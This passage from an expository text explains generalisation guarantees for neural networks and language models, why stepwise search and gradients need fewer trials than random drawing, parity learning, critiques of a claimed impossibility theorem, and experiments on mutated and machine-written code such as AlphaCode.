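These bounds can require an impractical number of examples when the candidates are all the settings of a neural network. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power 16 million possible settings. The basic bound would then require about 1.1 billion examples to guarantee an error below 1%, whereas the CIFAR-10 photograph collection has 50,000 training images.

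Counting settings exaggerates the problem, because many settings produce the same outputs. Learning theorists developed measures that depend on the outputs instead. The *VC dimension* is the largest number of cases that the candidates can label in every possible way. *Rademacher complexity* measures how well the best-fitting candidate matches random labels. If the candidates could fit only a few of the possible labellings, these measures would give useful guarantees even for a network with many parameters.

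In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on images whose labels had been replaced with random ones (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*). The networks fitted the random labels, although there was no pattern to learn. The same kinds of network, trained on the real labels, predicted the labels of new images well. Their success on new images therefore can't be explained by an inability to fit arbitrary labels.

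The networks can fit random labels because they have room to store them. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes take up about 166,000 bits, while the million-parameter network can hold 16 million bits. This is consistent with the theorem of Goldblum and colleagues, which rules out a good fit to random labels only for classifiers that are small compared with the dataset.

The experiment means that some settings of these networks pass the training set and fail on everything else. A guarantee that treats all settings alike has to hold for those too, so it is too weak to be useful for the setting that training finds. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise sense in which such enormous models are simple. They also proposed that any future measure of simplicity must give different results for networks trained on real labels and networks trained on random ones.

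### Giving programs unequal weights

The union bound does not require every candidate to get the same share of the risk. Before looking at the data, give each program *h* a weight *P*(*h*), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow it a share δ*P*(*h*) of the total risk δ. Then, except with probability δ, every program that passes all *m* tests has an error of at most

(ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / *m*.

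Giving every program equal weight reproduces the earlier result. With a suitable code, a program that takes *b* bits to describe can instead have a weight of 2⁻ᵇ, so its guarantee depends on *b* rather than on the number of candidates. Suppose the million-parameter network gets all 50,000 training images right, and still does when compressed to 5,000 bits. The compressed version then has an error of at most about 7% on new images, with a 0.1% risk that this bound fails. The many settings that memorise labels are still candidates, but their guarantees are weak because their descriptions are long.

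Most models also make some mistakes on the training set. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the version for that case. If *R̂*(*h*) is the share of *n* training examples that *h* gets wrong and *R*(*h*) is its true error, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every *h* satisfies

*R*(*h*) ≤ *R̂*(*h*) + √((ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*).

Here the training examples also serve as the tests, which is valid because the guarantee covers all the programs at once, including whichever one training produces. The weights don't have to describe the world correctly, and the learner doesn't have to use them. Badly chosen weights only weaken the guarantee.

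*PAC-Bayes* bounds, which date from the 1990s, extend the idea to programs chosen at random. Suppose a group of programs holds a share *s* of the total weight, and we pick one of them at random in proportion to the weights. Then ln(1/*s*) replaces ln(1/*P*(*h*)), and a small extra term appears. The guarantee covers the group's average error. It is better than the guarantee for a single member because specifying the group takes less information than specifying one program in it.

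Guess and check makes exactly this kind of choice. If passing programs hold a share *s* of the weight, the search takes 1/*s* draws on average, and the average error of the programs it could return is at most about ln(1/*s*)/*m*, plus the small term. With 70,000 tests and a risk of 0.1%, the average error is at most about 0.12% if 1 draw in 2¹⁰⁰ passes, and at most about 1% if 1 draw in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ passes. Using a finite set of tests instead of a perfect test means that the rarity of passing programs affects the guarantee as well as the length of the search, but the guarantee weakens far more slowly than the search lengthens.

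Wilson argues that these bounds supply the measure that Zhang and colleagues thought was missing. The *marginal likelihood* is the probability that a random draw reproduces the training labels. In Wilson's comparison on CIFAR-10, it falls for both kinds of model as experimenters scramble more of the labels, and the guarantee weakens with it. The measure therefore distinguishes real labels from random ones, as Zhang and colleagues required.

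Models other than neural networks can also fit noise. Wilson fits curves using powers of *x* up to the 150th, penalizing higher powers more. The fitted curve relies mostly on low powers and predicts well when the data follow a simple pattern, but it uses the high powers to fit pure noise perfectly. Wilson calls this kind of preference a *soft inductive bias* because it makes complicated rules less likely without excluding them.

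To compute a guarantee, one trains a network by any method, compresses it, measures its error on the training set, and puts that error and the size of the compressed file into the formula. The strongest example Wilson cites is a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues for a network with millions of parameters. With 95% confidence, the network's error on new CIFAR-10 images is at most 16.6%, compared with 90% for random guessing.

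This explains why a network that fits its data and compresses well will generalise, but not why training finds such networks. Wilson discusses several possible reasons why larger networks seem to be more strongly biased towards compressible solutions, but still considers the question open.

### Guarantees for language models

Language models are a harder case because of their size. They assign a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Their loss is the cross-entropy described earlier, averaged over tokens and measured in *nats* when the logarithms are natural. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, giving every token the same probability results in a loss of about 11 nats, so a guarantee above that is *vacuous*, meaning that guessing would also meet it.

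*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first informative guarantees for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters. It treated each document as one example because tokens within a document are not independent. But large models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so the method required extreme compression, and the compressed models generated poor text.

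*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) instead used the far larger number of tokens. This allowed milder compression and gave informative guarantees for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that people use in practice. It also narrowed the guarantee to how well the model would predict a fresh draw of each next token when the preceding text is the same as in the training data. This is weaker than a guarantee about entirely new documents.

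*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) estimates the size of these guarantees, assuming 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget, and 3 bits to store each parameter. The guaranteed loss is then about 1.8 nats above the training loss, which is about 2 nats. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of about 13%, and 3.8 nats corresponds to about 2%. Guessing would give it 0.002%. The guarantee therefore proves that the model has learned a great deal that carries over to fresh tokens, but the model could still do much worse on them than its training loss suggests.

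The largest part of that gap comes from storing the parameters. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) describe a model much more briefly by recording how to retrain it. At each step, a "student" model generates batches of text from a known random seed, and a "teacher" model trained on real data selects one for the student to train on. Anyone who has the seed and the list of selections can rebuild the student exactly. Each selection takes few bits to record if the two models nearly agree, so the description's length depends on how much the student learns from the teacher, not on its number of parameters.

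With a fixed 2 billion characters of training text, the guaranteed loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the student grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. Guessing at random among the 96 possible characters would give a loss of about 4.6. With 20 characters per parameter instead, the guaranteed gap for the largest of these students was 0.26 nats. These per-character figures are not directly comparable with the 1.8 nats per token above. They apply to the student, not to the teacher or to a model trained in the ordinary way.

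Qiu and colleagues also tried training repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the description of the model grew faster than the loss fell. The best guarantee came after about one pass through the data. A low training loss is weaker evidence if reaching it took many bits from the training set.

The description can be even shorter when developers adjust an existing model, because they can treat that model as fixed and describe only the change. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) applied this to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and training makes successful answers more likely. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model without tight limits on the size of the change. They then trained a second copy to imitate it using far fewer adjustable numbers,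 and rounded each to one of five values. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51% above the original model's accuracy and within 6 to 11% of the adjusted model's measured accuracy.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) did the same for models that judge whether another model's answer is safe, using a dataset of about 300,000 labelled answers. With LoRA, a common method of adjusting models, the change took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. The resulting guarantee was vacuous because it allowed an error of 100%. With a much more restricted adjustment, the guaranteed error was between 16.9% and 22.6%, depending on the model, and the most compact change to an 8-billion-parameter judge took only 80 bits. The restriction raised the error on test data by 2.1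 to 6.7 percentage points compared with LoRA.

The same accounting covers the choice among several finished versions. Lamb and colleagues add log₂ *K* bits, rounded up, for choosing among *K* configurations, so choosing among a thousand adds ten bits. This is the same logarithm that appears in the union bound.

The original model can be treated as fixed only if its training did not use the examples that the guarantee is based on. Otherwise the model might already contain the answers to those examples, and the short description of the change would not include them. Outsiders often cannot check whether a model was trained on a public collection of mathematics questions.

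A developer who has plenty of new labelled examples can get a tighter guarantee without compression. For one finished model and 10,000 new items, the margin is the 1.4 points in the table above, whatever the model's size. Compression bounds are useful when labelled examples are scarce, because all of them can be used for training. Unlike a test score alone, these bounds also show that a model's success on its training data cannot be mostly memorisation.

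### What the guarantees assume

All these results require the tests to come from the same source as the cases the program will handle in use. Zhu and colleagues state that their guarantees fail if the tasks change, unless someone collects labelled examples of the new ones. Lamb and colleagues list changes that would require a new calculation for a safety judge, including a different mix of user requests or new standing instructions to the model whose answers it judges. A risk of 0.1% in the formula covers only an unlucky draw of tests, not the possibility that the tests came from the wrong source.

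The scoring must also be correct. If a test marks a certain kind of wrong answer as right, a program that gives such answers can pass any number of tests. The formula then limits only the errors that the test can detect.

Even if the test cases come from the right source and are scored correctly, the guarantee limits only the share of cases a program gets wrong, and it counts all errors equally. An error rate of 1% might consist of harmless slips or of the few cases where a mistake is disastrous. Ruling out failures that are ten times rarer takes about ten times as many tests. Excluding every program that fails more than once in a million cases from a list of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs, with a 0.1% risk of missing one, would take about 700 million tests.

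Finally, the bounds do not say how to find a passing program, and they hold even if no candidate passes at all.

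## Why step-by-step selection can need far fewer trials than random drawing

The number of trials needed to find a passing program depends on how much each failed attempt reveals about where to look next. A puzzle shows how large this effect can be. Someone tosses a coin 100 times and records the results as a string of 100 bits, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A searcher has to find the string by submitting guesses, and each guess gets a score.

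There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Drawing strings at random until one is right takes that many tries on average. At a billion tries a second, this would take about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

### What the score reveals

Now suppose the score is the number of correct bits. The searcher starts from a random string, which typically has about 50 bits right, then flips one randomly chosen bit at a time and keeps the flip if the score rises. With *k* bits still wrong, a flip corrects one with probability *k*/100, so the next improvement takes 100/*k* tries on average. From 50 wrong bits, the total is

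100 × (1/50 + 1/49 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 450.

On average, the first correction takes two tries and the last takes 100, because by then most flips spoil a bit that was already right. A searcher that flips each bit once, in order, could finish in about 100 tries.

If the score is only "right" or "wrong", finding the correct string takes about 6 × 10²⁹ tries on average, even for a searcher who never repeats a guess. Flipping one bit at a time doesn't help, because a string with 99 correct bits gets the same score as a string with none.

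The correct string is equally rare in both versions, so the score accounts for the whole difference in the number of trials. Even coarse partial credit greatly reduces that number. If the score is the number of correct ten-bit blocks, the searcher can redraw one block at random until the score rises, which takes about 1,024 tries, and then move on to the next.

| The score counts | Tries, on average | Time at a billion tries a second |
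|---|---|---|
| correct strings (0 or 1) | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |
| correct halves | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 26 days |
| correct blocks of ten bits | 10,000 | 10 microseconds |
| correct bits | 450 | under 1 microsecond |

Each block is a small version of the cliff that evolution cannot jump in Gyges's comparison. A blind search can get over a ten-bit cliff easily, and a 50-bit cliff with many more trials.

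A score can also lead a search away from the answer. Suppose it gives one point for each wrong bit, except that the correct string gets 101. A searcher who keeps only improvements will arrive at the opposite of the hidden string and stay there, because every single flip lowers the score. This method misuses a score that contains enough information to solve the puzzle, since someone who knew the scoring rule could flip all 100 bits at once and get the hidden string.

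### What a gradient adds

In gradient descent, each trial gives a slope for every adjustable number as well as a score. Suppose each guess is 100 numbers between 0 and 1 instead of 100 bits, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between these numbers and the hidden bits. If every number starts at 0.5, the slope is −1 wherever the hidden bit is 1 and +1 wherever it is 0. Moving each number by 0.5 in the direction opposite to its slope produces the hidden string in one step.

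In a neural network, an algorithm called *backpropagation* computes the slopes by working backwards from the error through the network's formula and reusing intermediate results. Computing the slopes for all parameters this way takes roughly three times the work of computing the loss once. In a network with a million parameters, measuring the slopes by nudging one parameter at a time would take a million extra calculations of the loss.

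Whitelam and colleagues proved that small random mutations, combined with selection, follow gradient descent on average, but the proof does not cover how many trials this takes. Mutation and selection need far more trials than gradient descent needs steps. In a network with a million parameters, a random change typically moves only about a thousandth as far along the direction of steepest descent as a gradient step of the same length, and half of all random changes increase the loss.

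Real networks still need many steps. A slope describes the effect of a tiny change to one parameter while the others stay fixed, but in a network the best value for one parameter depends on the rest. Training therefore has to recompute the slopes after each small step.

### Why large networks seldom get stuck

Gradient descent could in principle get stuck, like the searcher at the opposite string, at a point where every small change increases the loss. A point where all the slopes are zero is a trap of this kind only if the loss curves upwards in every direction. If it curves downwards in even one direction, the point is a *saddle point*, and training can escape.

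If the curvature in each of a million directions were an independent coin toss, only 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ zero-slope points would curve upward in every direction and trap the search. This is also a counting argument, and nothing guarantees that curvature behaves like coin tosses. Dauphin and colleagues provided some evidence in 2014, when they found that zero-slope points with a high error in small networks tended to curve downward in many directions.

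More direct evidence comes from the random-label experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which training reached a good score even though there was no pattern to learn.

Making a network larger appears to help gradient descent succeed. Du and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent from a random start will very probably bring the training error of a simple two-layer network to zero if the network is wide enough. Their proof requires networks far wider than those used in practice, so it suggests why practical training works but doesn't fully explain it. Hodas and Stinis (2018), in *Doing the impossible*, compare training to protein folding, in which a molecule finds its shape without trying every arrangement. They propose that some mechanism confines both processes to a region with far fewer dimensions than the full space.

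### Parity and the missing signal

Training can also fail without encountering a trap. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) studies problems where the gradient is easy to compute but contains almost no information about the right answer, with *parity* as the main example.

In this problem, the hidden string marks which positions of an input count. The label is "odd" or "even", depending on the number of 1s in those positions. If the hidden string is 1011, the first, third and fourth positions count. The input 1110 has two 1s in those positions, so its label is "even". With 100 positions there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible parities, one for each hidden string.

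A guess that is wrong about one position predicts the label correctly for exactly half of all inputs, because that position contains a 1 half the time. A guess that is wrong about 50 positions is equally accurate. Accuracy therefore doesn't show how close a wrong guess is, as in the version of the puzzle where the score is only "right" or "wrong".

Yet a little over 100 random labelled examples are usually enough to find the hidden string. Each example gives an equation about the string, in arithmetic that tracks only whether numbers are odd or even. Elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, then solves them in about a million simple operations. So neither the amount of data nor the difficulty of the computation explains why gradient descent fails.

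The explanation is a theorem about how much the gradient depends on the target. Let *F*ₕ(*w*) be the average loss of a network with parameters *w* when the true rule is *h*, and suppose *h* is equally likely to be any member of a collection *H* of mutually uncorrelated rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that

Var(∇*F*ₕ(*w*)) ≤ *G*(*w*)² / |*H*|,

where |*H*| is the number of rules and *G*(*w*)² is an upper limit on the average squared size of the slopes of the network's output. The variance here measures how much the gradient changes from one target to another.

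For a loss of half the squared error, the reason is short. If *p* is the network's output, the gradient is

∇*F*ₕ(*w*) = E[*p*(*x*)∇*p*(*x*)] − E[*h*(*x*)∇*p*(*x*)],

where E is the average over inputs *x*. Only the last term involves the target, and it measures the correlation between the target and the slopes of the output. No function can correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated rules, because its squared correlations with all of them add up to at most its own average square. The 2¹⁰⁰ parities must therefore share a total of at most *G*², which leaves an average of *G*²/2¹⁰⁰ each.

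The part that depends on the target typically has a size equal to the square root of this, at most about one part in 10¹⁵ of *G*. The 32-bit numbers common in computing store only about seven digits, so rounding errors would be much larger than that part. Making the network wider or deeper does not help, because the theorem holds for every network.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with ten times as many hidden units as input bits, enough to represent any parity. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as the number of bits increased, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing. With 30 bits, the useful part of the gradient is at most about 1/33,000 of *G*. Averaging over *B* examples leaves a random error of roughly 1/√*B*, so detecting a signal that small would take about a billion examples per step, as many as there are parities on 30 bits.

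The difficulty comes from the number of possible targets. If only three of the 100 positions count, there are 161,700 possible targets, and the theorem allows a signal of up to about 1/400 of *G*. A parity known in advance, such as one where every position counts, is not hard either, because engineers can choose a network that suits it.

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) cautions that none of this proves that SGD cannot learn parity. The formal impossibility result that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite covers methods that receive each gradient with a tiny arbitrary error. The average gradient hides the target, but the gradients for individual examples still depend on their labels, and the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from them. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) predicts that gradient descent could learn a random parity in feasible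 time from carefully designed starting parameters that don't depend on the target. Ordinary networks start from random values instead, and they do fail to learn parity.

### How intermediate steps restore the signal

Partial credit can make parity feasible to learn, just as it made the hidden string feasible to find. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with small pictures, each showing a line that slopes up or down. The network received several pictures at once and had to predict a parity computed from all their slopes. They trained one version only on the final answer and another on both the final answer and the correct slope for each picture.

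The version with the extra labels learned far faster, and the gap grew rapidly with the number of pictures. It had 2,500 training steps, while the version that saw only final answers had 20,000 and still made no progress once the problem was large enough. Learning to recognise one slope is an ordinary task with a useful gradient, and once the network can do that, it has much less left to learn.

Language models can get similar help from *chain of thought*, which means writing out intermediate results before answering. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, analysed a one-layer transformer, a small version of the network behind most language models. They broke a parity into a tree of smaller ones, each combining two earlier values. The model learned the parity in a single gradient update when the loss also scored these intermediate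 values and the model received the correct earlier values at each step. Training on the final answer alone took a very large number of updates.

There are only 4,950 ways to choose a pair from 100 positions, so a step that combines two of them has few possible targets, and its gradient can carry a strong signal. But someone has to supply the intermediate labels, and for a random parity, only someone who already knows which positions count can write them. The labels therefore give the learner information that the final answers alone did not provide in a usable form.

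### A theorem about learning human behaviour

Parity is a simple rule that a standard training method can fail to learn. *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* makes the much broader claim that no feasible method of any kind can learn human-like behaviour from data. In the paper's thought experiment, an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can draw unlimited samples from a distribution *D*. Each sample pairs a situation *s*, described in *n* bits, with a behaviour *b* that a person might show in it. For each situation, a subset *B*ₛ of the possible behaviours *B* counts as human-like.

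Dr. Ingenia must find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit *K*, such that

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the probability of picking a suitable behaviour by chance. The required advantage ε(*n*) can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. If it is 1/*n*², for example, an advantage of one in a million is enough for situations of 1,000 bits. Dr. Ingenia also needs to succeed only some of the time, has error-free data, may use any learning method, and has a guarantee that a suitable program exists.

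The proof builds on a problem named Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver can draw samples that pair *n*-bit inputs with yes/no labels, and must decide which of two cases holds. Either an efficient program of at most *k* bits predicts every label, or no program of that size beats 50% accuracy by more than an amount that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*n*. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

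Van Rooij and colleagues then suppose that a fast method for Dr. Ingenia's task exists. A solver could run it on samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, test the resulting programs on fresh samples, and answer "perfect" if the best one clearly beat chance. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such method exists.

The paper concludes from this that existing AI systems are "decoys" that seem to succeed because the tests are not rigorous enough. It says that however much AI improves, "it will be off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations". It also rules out building human-like cognition piece by piece, since a fast way to build and combine the pieces would be a fast way to build the whole.

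### Where the argument breaks

The paper's example of a conversation has 10²⁷⁰ possible situations, about as many as there are strings of 897 bits. With a score that counts correct bits, the searcher from the start of this section would find a particular string of that length in about 6,000 tries, which supports Gyges's objection to the example.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies the flaw in the proof itself. The paper he criticises introduces *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but its proof applies the learning method to samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn well from human behaviour but fail on those other samples, in which case it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

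Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing "human-like behaviour" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a large photograph collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would also prove that learning to classify those images is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it years ago. It would even rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

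A general result about learning still holds. If certain standard conjectures about computation are true, then for any fast learning method there are distributions it cannot learn, even though an efficient program would predict them. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known since Valiant's work in 1984 that some easily computed functions are not learnable.

One could try to repair the proof by showing that human behaviour is among the hard distributions, but that would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. The closest thing to a defence that Guerzhoy reports is that the proof allows only distributions a computer can sample efficiently, which the paper and its first author both point out. But this restriction still allows distributions that consist mostly of gibberish no person would produce, so it does not bring the theorem much closer to human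 behaviour.

Another possible repair starts from the fact that people can carry out complicated algorithms, some of which might be impossible to learn from their inputs and outputs alone. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for such work, and that including the written steps in the data may make learning easier. Including the steps made parity easier to learn. Adding working computer code for the algorithm may help even more.

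The theorem's low standard is also a problem for this repair. Dr. Ingenia's program needs to beat chance only slightly, averaged over all situations. It would pass if it beat chance in ordinary conversation and matched chance on everything else, as long as ordinary conversation made up a reasonable share of the situations. So even if a small part of human behaviour were unlearnable, that would not be enough to prove the original claim.

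The paper calls its result a reliable lower bound on the difficulty of the real task because it gives Dr. Ingenia perfect data and other advantages. Guerzhoy answers that these advantages make the task easier, but that requiring the method to handle every distribution may make it much harder. The objection is correct and removes the support for the paper's conclusions about existing systems. It does not show that learning human-like behaviour is feasible, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does.

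Van Rooij and Guest restated the original conclusion in the 2026 article *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that existing systems cannot have human-like general abilities because engineers built them in limited time. They treat the theorem as settled and do not answer the objection about the distribution.

### What worst-case hardness predicts

The theorem is a *worst-case* result, meaning it rules out any method that works quickly on every version of a problem. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that someone might still solve a particular version by exploiting a regularity in it, accept an approximate answer, or avoid the problem altogether.

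Guerzhoy's example is *satisfiability*, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that they meet every condition on a list. Computer scientists know of no method that solves all such problems quickly, but a fast method solves every one in which each condition involves at most two variables. Someone who knows only that a problem is a satisfiability problem cannot tell whether it is one of the easy ones.

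Intractability also concerns how the resources a method needs grow as problems get larger. A system can do well with situations of one size without refuting the theorem, because the theorem doesn't predict failure at any particular size. A method whose needs eventually grow out of reach may still be practical for everything people want to use it for.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) uses the origin of humans to challenge the hardness claim. Physical processes on Earth produced people who use language. If producing such beings is intractable, then either a very unlikely event happened here, or P = NP, meaning that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most experts believe P ≠ NP. But this dilemma assumes that producing humans in particular was hard. Evolution had to succeed in one case, and worst-case hardness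 does not establish how difficult that case was, just as it does not establish how difficult human behaviour is to learn.

Predicting failure on an ordinary problem requires evidence about where the problem comes from. The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) observes that AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits people hoped for from P = NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. Cryptographers design codes to be hard to break for randomly chosen keys, not just in the worst case. In a well-designed cipher, decrypting with a key that has one wrong bit produces the same kind of nonsense as decrypting with a random key, so a searcher who is one bit away from the right key can't tell that they are close.

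## Experiments with random, mutated and machine-written code

The French mathematician Marcel-Paul Schützenberger thought that computer programs were about as fragile as cipher keys, and that random changes would almost never leave a program working. He said so in April 1966 at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia, where mathematicians and biologists had met to debate whether random mutation and natural selection can explain evolution. Moorhead and Kaplan (1967) published the talks and discussions as *Mathematical Challenges to the Neo-Darwinian Interpretation of Evolution*.

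Schützenberger compared an organism's genes to a book. Mutations are like printing errors that drop, repeat or replace letters regardless of meaning, but selection acts on the organism the book describes. He saw no reason why small changes to the text should produce related changes in the organism, and he cited computers as evidence that they would not. He said that if someone changes a program at random, by letters or by blocks, the chance of even seeing what it would compute is below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because "it just jams". His talk gave no program, sample size or count.

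The geneticist Richard Lewontin answered that an enzyme often still works after one amino acid is replaced, though it may work best at a different acidity, for example. Schützenberger accepted the examples but asked what principle made them possible, since he knew of no artificial system with the same property. Alex Fraser, another participant, agreed that a computer will not produce sense merely by changing letters at random. But he said that in simulations of a simple genetic system with selection, the computer can reach a suitable answer step by step along many paths, and does so surprisingly fast. The physicist Victor Weisskopf concluded that the two sides disagreed about what share of random changes make sense. Researchers have since measured that share for programs.

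### Programs drawn at random

Langdon and Poli (1998), in *Boolean Functions Fitness Spaces*, recorded what small logic programs computed. The programs combined three yes/no inputs using AND, OR and their negations. Langdon and Poli examined every program of up to 13 symbols and a random sample of 10 million at each greater length they studied.

There are 256 possible rules for turning three yes/no inputs into one answer. Once programs were long enough to compute a particular rule, the share that computed it soon levelled off as length increased. The number of programs grows exponentially with length, so the number that compute the rule does too. For these rules, then, allowing longer programs does not make a randomly chosen one much less likely to work.

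Random programs compute some rules far less often than others. Langdon and Poli looked for programs that compute parity, the odd-or-even rule that gradient descent struggles to learn, for six inputs. About 90% of random programs were right for exactly 32 of the 64 possible input combinations, and the best in the sample was right for 37. When they added a fifth operation, XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, some random programs were right for all 64. The odds again depended on the programming language, because XOR is itself a parity rule for two inputs and makes parity for six much easier to write.

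These logic programs cannot crash or run forever. Langdon and Poli (2006), in *The Halting Probability in von Neumann Architectures*, simulated a simple computer whose programs can jump back to earlier instructions and so may never stop. The share of random programs that halt approaches zero as the programs get longer, but it shrinks slowly. *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* gives their estimate as about 1/√*N* for programs of length *N*, which is 1 in 100 for a length of 10,000. The share would fall to Schützenberger's 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ only at a length of 10²⁰⁰⁰.

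A program that halts may still do nothing useful. Langdon proved that most long random programs made of a plain list of instructions give the same output whatever the input. Most of the others compute simple functions. An instruction can overwrite a value that depended on the input, and once all such values are gone, later instructions cannot recover the input.

Programs that ignore their input are also very hard to break. Langdon (2003) reports in *Convergence of Program Fitness Landscapes* that changing a single instruction has no effect on almost all of them. They have little function for a change to damage, so a fair test of Schützenberger's claim has to start with software that does something.

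### Random edits to working software

Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, ran such a test on 22 working programs, from sorting routines of about 30 lines to widely used tools and web servers. Each random edit copied, deleted or swapped either whole statements in the source code or single instructions in the *assembly code*, the low-level version that a compiler produces. For each program, the researchers made at least 200 versions with each kind of edit at each of these two levels, then ran the program's tests on them. They edited only code that the tests run, because changes to any other code would pass automatically.

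On average, 36.8% of the edited versions passed every test. The lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

Poor tests could explain some of this, so Schulte and colleagues compared programs with different kinds of tests. On average, the share of edits that still passed was 43.7% for real-world software with patchy tests, 29.8% for a group of research programs with up to 13,494 tests each, and 26.7% for sorting programs whose tests run every instruction. Better tests catch more bad edits, but a substantial share of all edits still passes. The researchers also read 35 passing versions of one sorting program and found that all of them sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing between the numbers, ten changed internal values that never affected the result, and six did redundant work.

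When the test required only that the same sorting program compile and run without crashing, 84.8% of edited versions passed. In Schützenberger's terms, about 15% of edits jammed the program.

Moving whole statements around leaves each one as legal code, whereas a random typing error would more often produce something that the compiler rejects. But Schützenberger had said that the size of the unit didn't matter, and for blocks of code his estimate was wrong by hundreds of orders of magnitude. His question about principles holds up better. He argued that nothing interesting could happen "without some built-in matching" between a text and what it does. Programming languages have a good deal of this matching because people designed them that way, but the experiment does not explain how genes came to have it.

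An edited program also keeps nearly everything that made the original work. The edits copy or move statements that a programmer already wrote for the task, whereas in a randomly generated program all the statements have to be right at once.

Another experiment shows how much testing after each change matters. About 26% of random edits to the assembly code of one sorting program were harmless. Making 250 edits at once, each with that same independent chance of being harmless, would leave a working program about once in 10¹⁴⁶ attempts. Schulte and colleagues instead tested after every edit, kept only versions that passed, and reached programs 250 edits from the original that still sorted correctly. At about four tries per harmless edit, reaching one such program takes roughly 1,000 tries. Testing after each edit saves attempts for the same reason as in the puzzle of the hidden 100-bit string.

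Harmless edits can occasionally be useful. The researchers planted bugs in 11 programs and generated populations of 5,000 edited versions that passed the existing tests. They left out the test that would reveal the bug. For eight of the programs, at least one version also passed that test.

Selection can also find programs that random drawing would rarely produce. *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming* (2011) measured how rare working programs were and how many generations it took to evolve one by altering and recombining the best scorers of each generation. In one set of trials, a stricter requirement made working programs about 170 times rarer, from 1 in 12,000 random programs to 1 in 2.1 million, but the number of generations needed rose only about 13 times, from 7 to 89.5. Thirteen is roughly the square root of 170, and the same square-root relation held for an easier requirement.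 The comparison is rough because the evolved programs differed in length from the random ones used to measure rarity.

### Drawing programs from a trained model

A language model trained on code can write a program from just a description of the task, whereas random edits need a working program to start from. DeepMind's AlphaCode combined such a model with guess and check on a very large scale (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*).

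AlphaCode's developers trained it on 715 gigabytes of public code, then on past problems from programming competitions. A competition problem has a long description, one or more example inputs with their correct outputs, and hidden tests that a program must pass to count as a solution. For each new problem, AlphaCode generated up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. It ran them on the examples and discarded the roughly 99% that failed.

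Thousands of candidates could still remain, but AlphaCode could submit only ten. It ran them on additional inputs that another model had generated, grouped programs that gave the same outputs, and submitted one from each of the largest groups. Programs in a large group are more likely to be correct, because correct programs tend to behave alike while wrong ones can differ in many ways.

AlphaCode solved 21.0% of the problems that its developers used for tuning with 1,000 samples per problem, 31.8% with 100,000, and 34.2% with a million. The returns from extra samples diminished quickly, as a thousand times as many samples added about 13 percentage points. On a separate test set, it solved 29.6% of the problems with 100,000 samples each. In ten simulated competitions, it ranked on average within the top 54.3% of participants.

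In *A short comment on AlphaCode*, Davis (2022) compared the method to remarkably well-trained monkeys typing *Hamlet*. He estimated that without the examples, AlphaCode's success rate would fall by a factor of about 100, while human programmers would usually still manage with a little more work.

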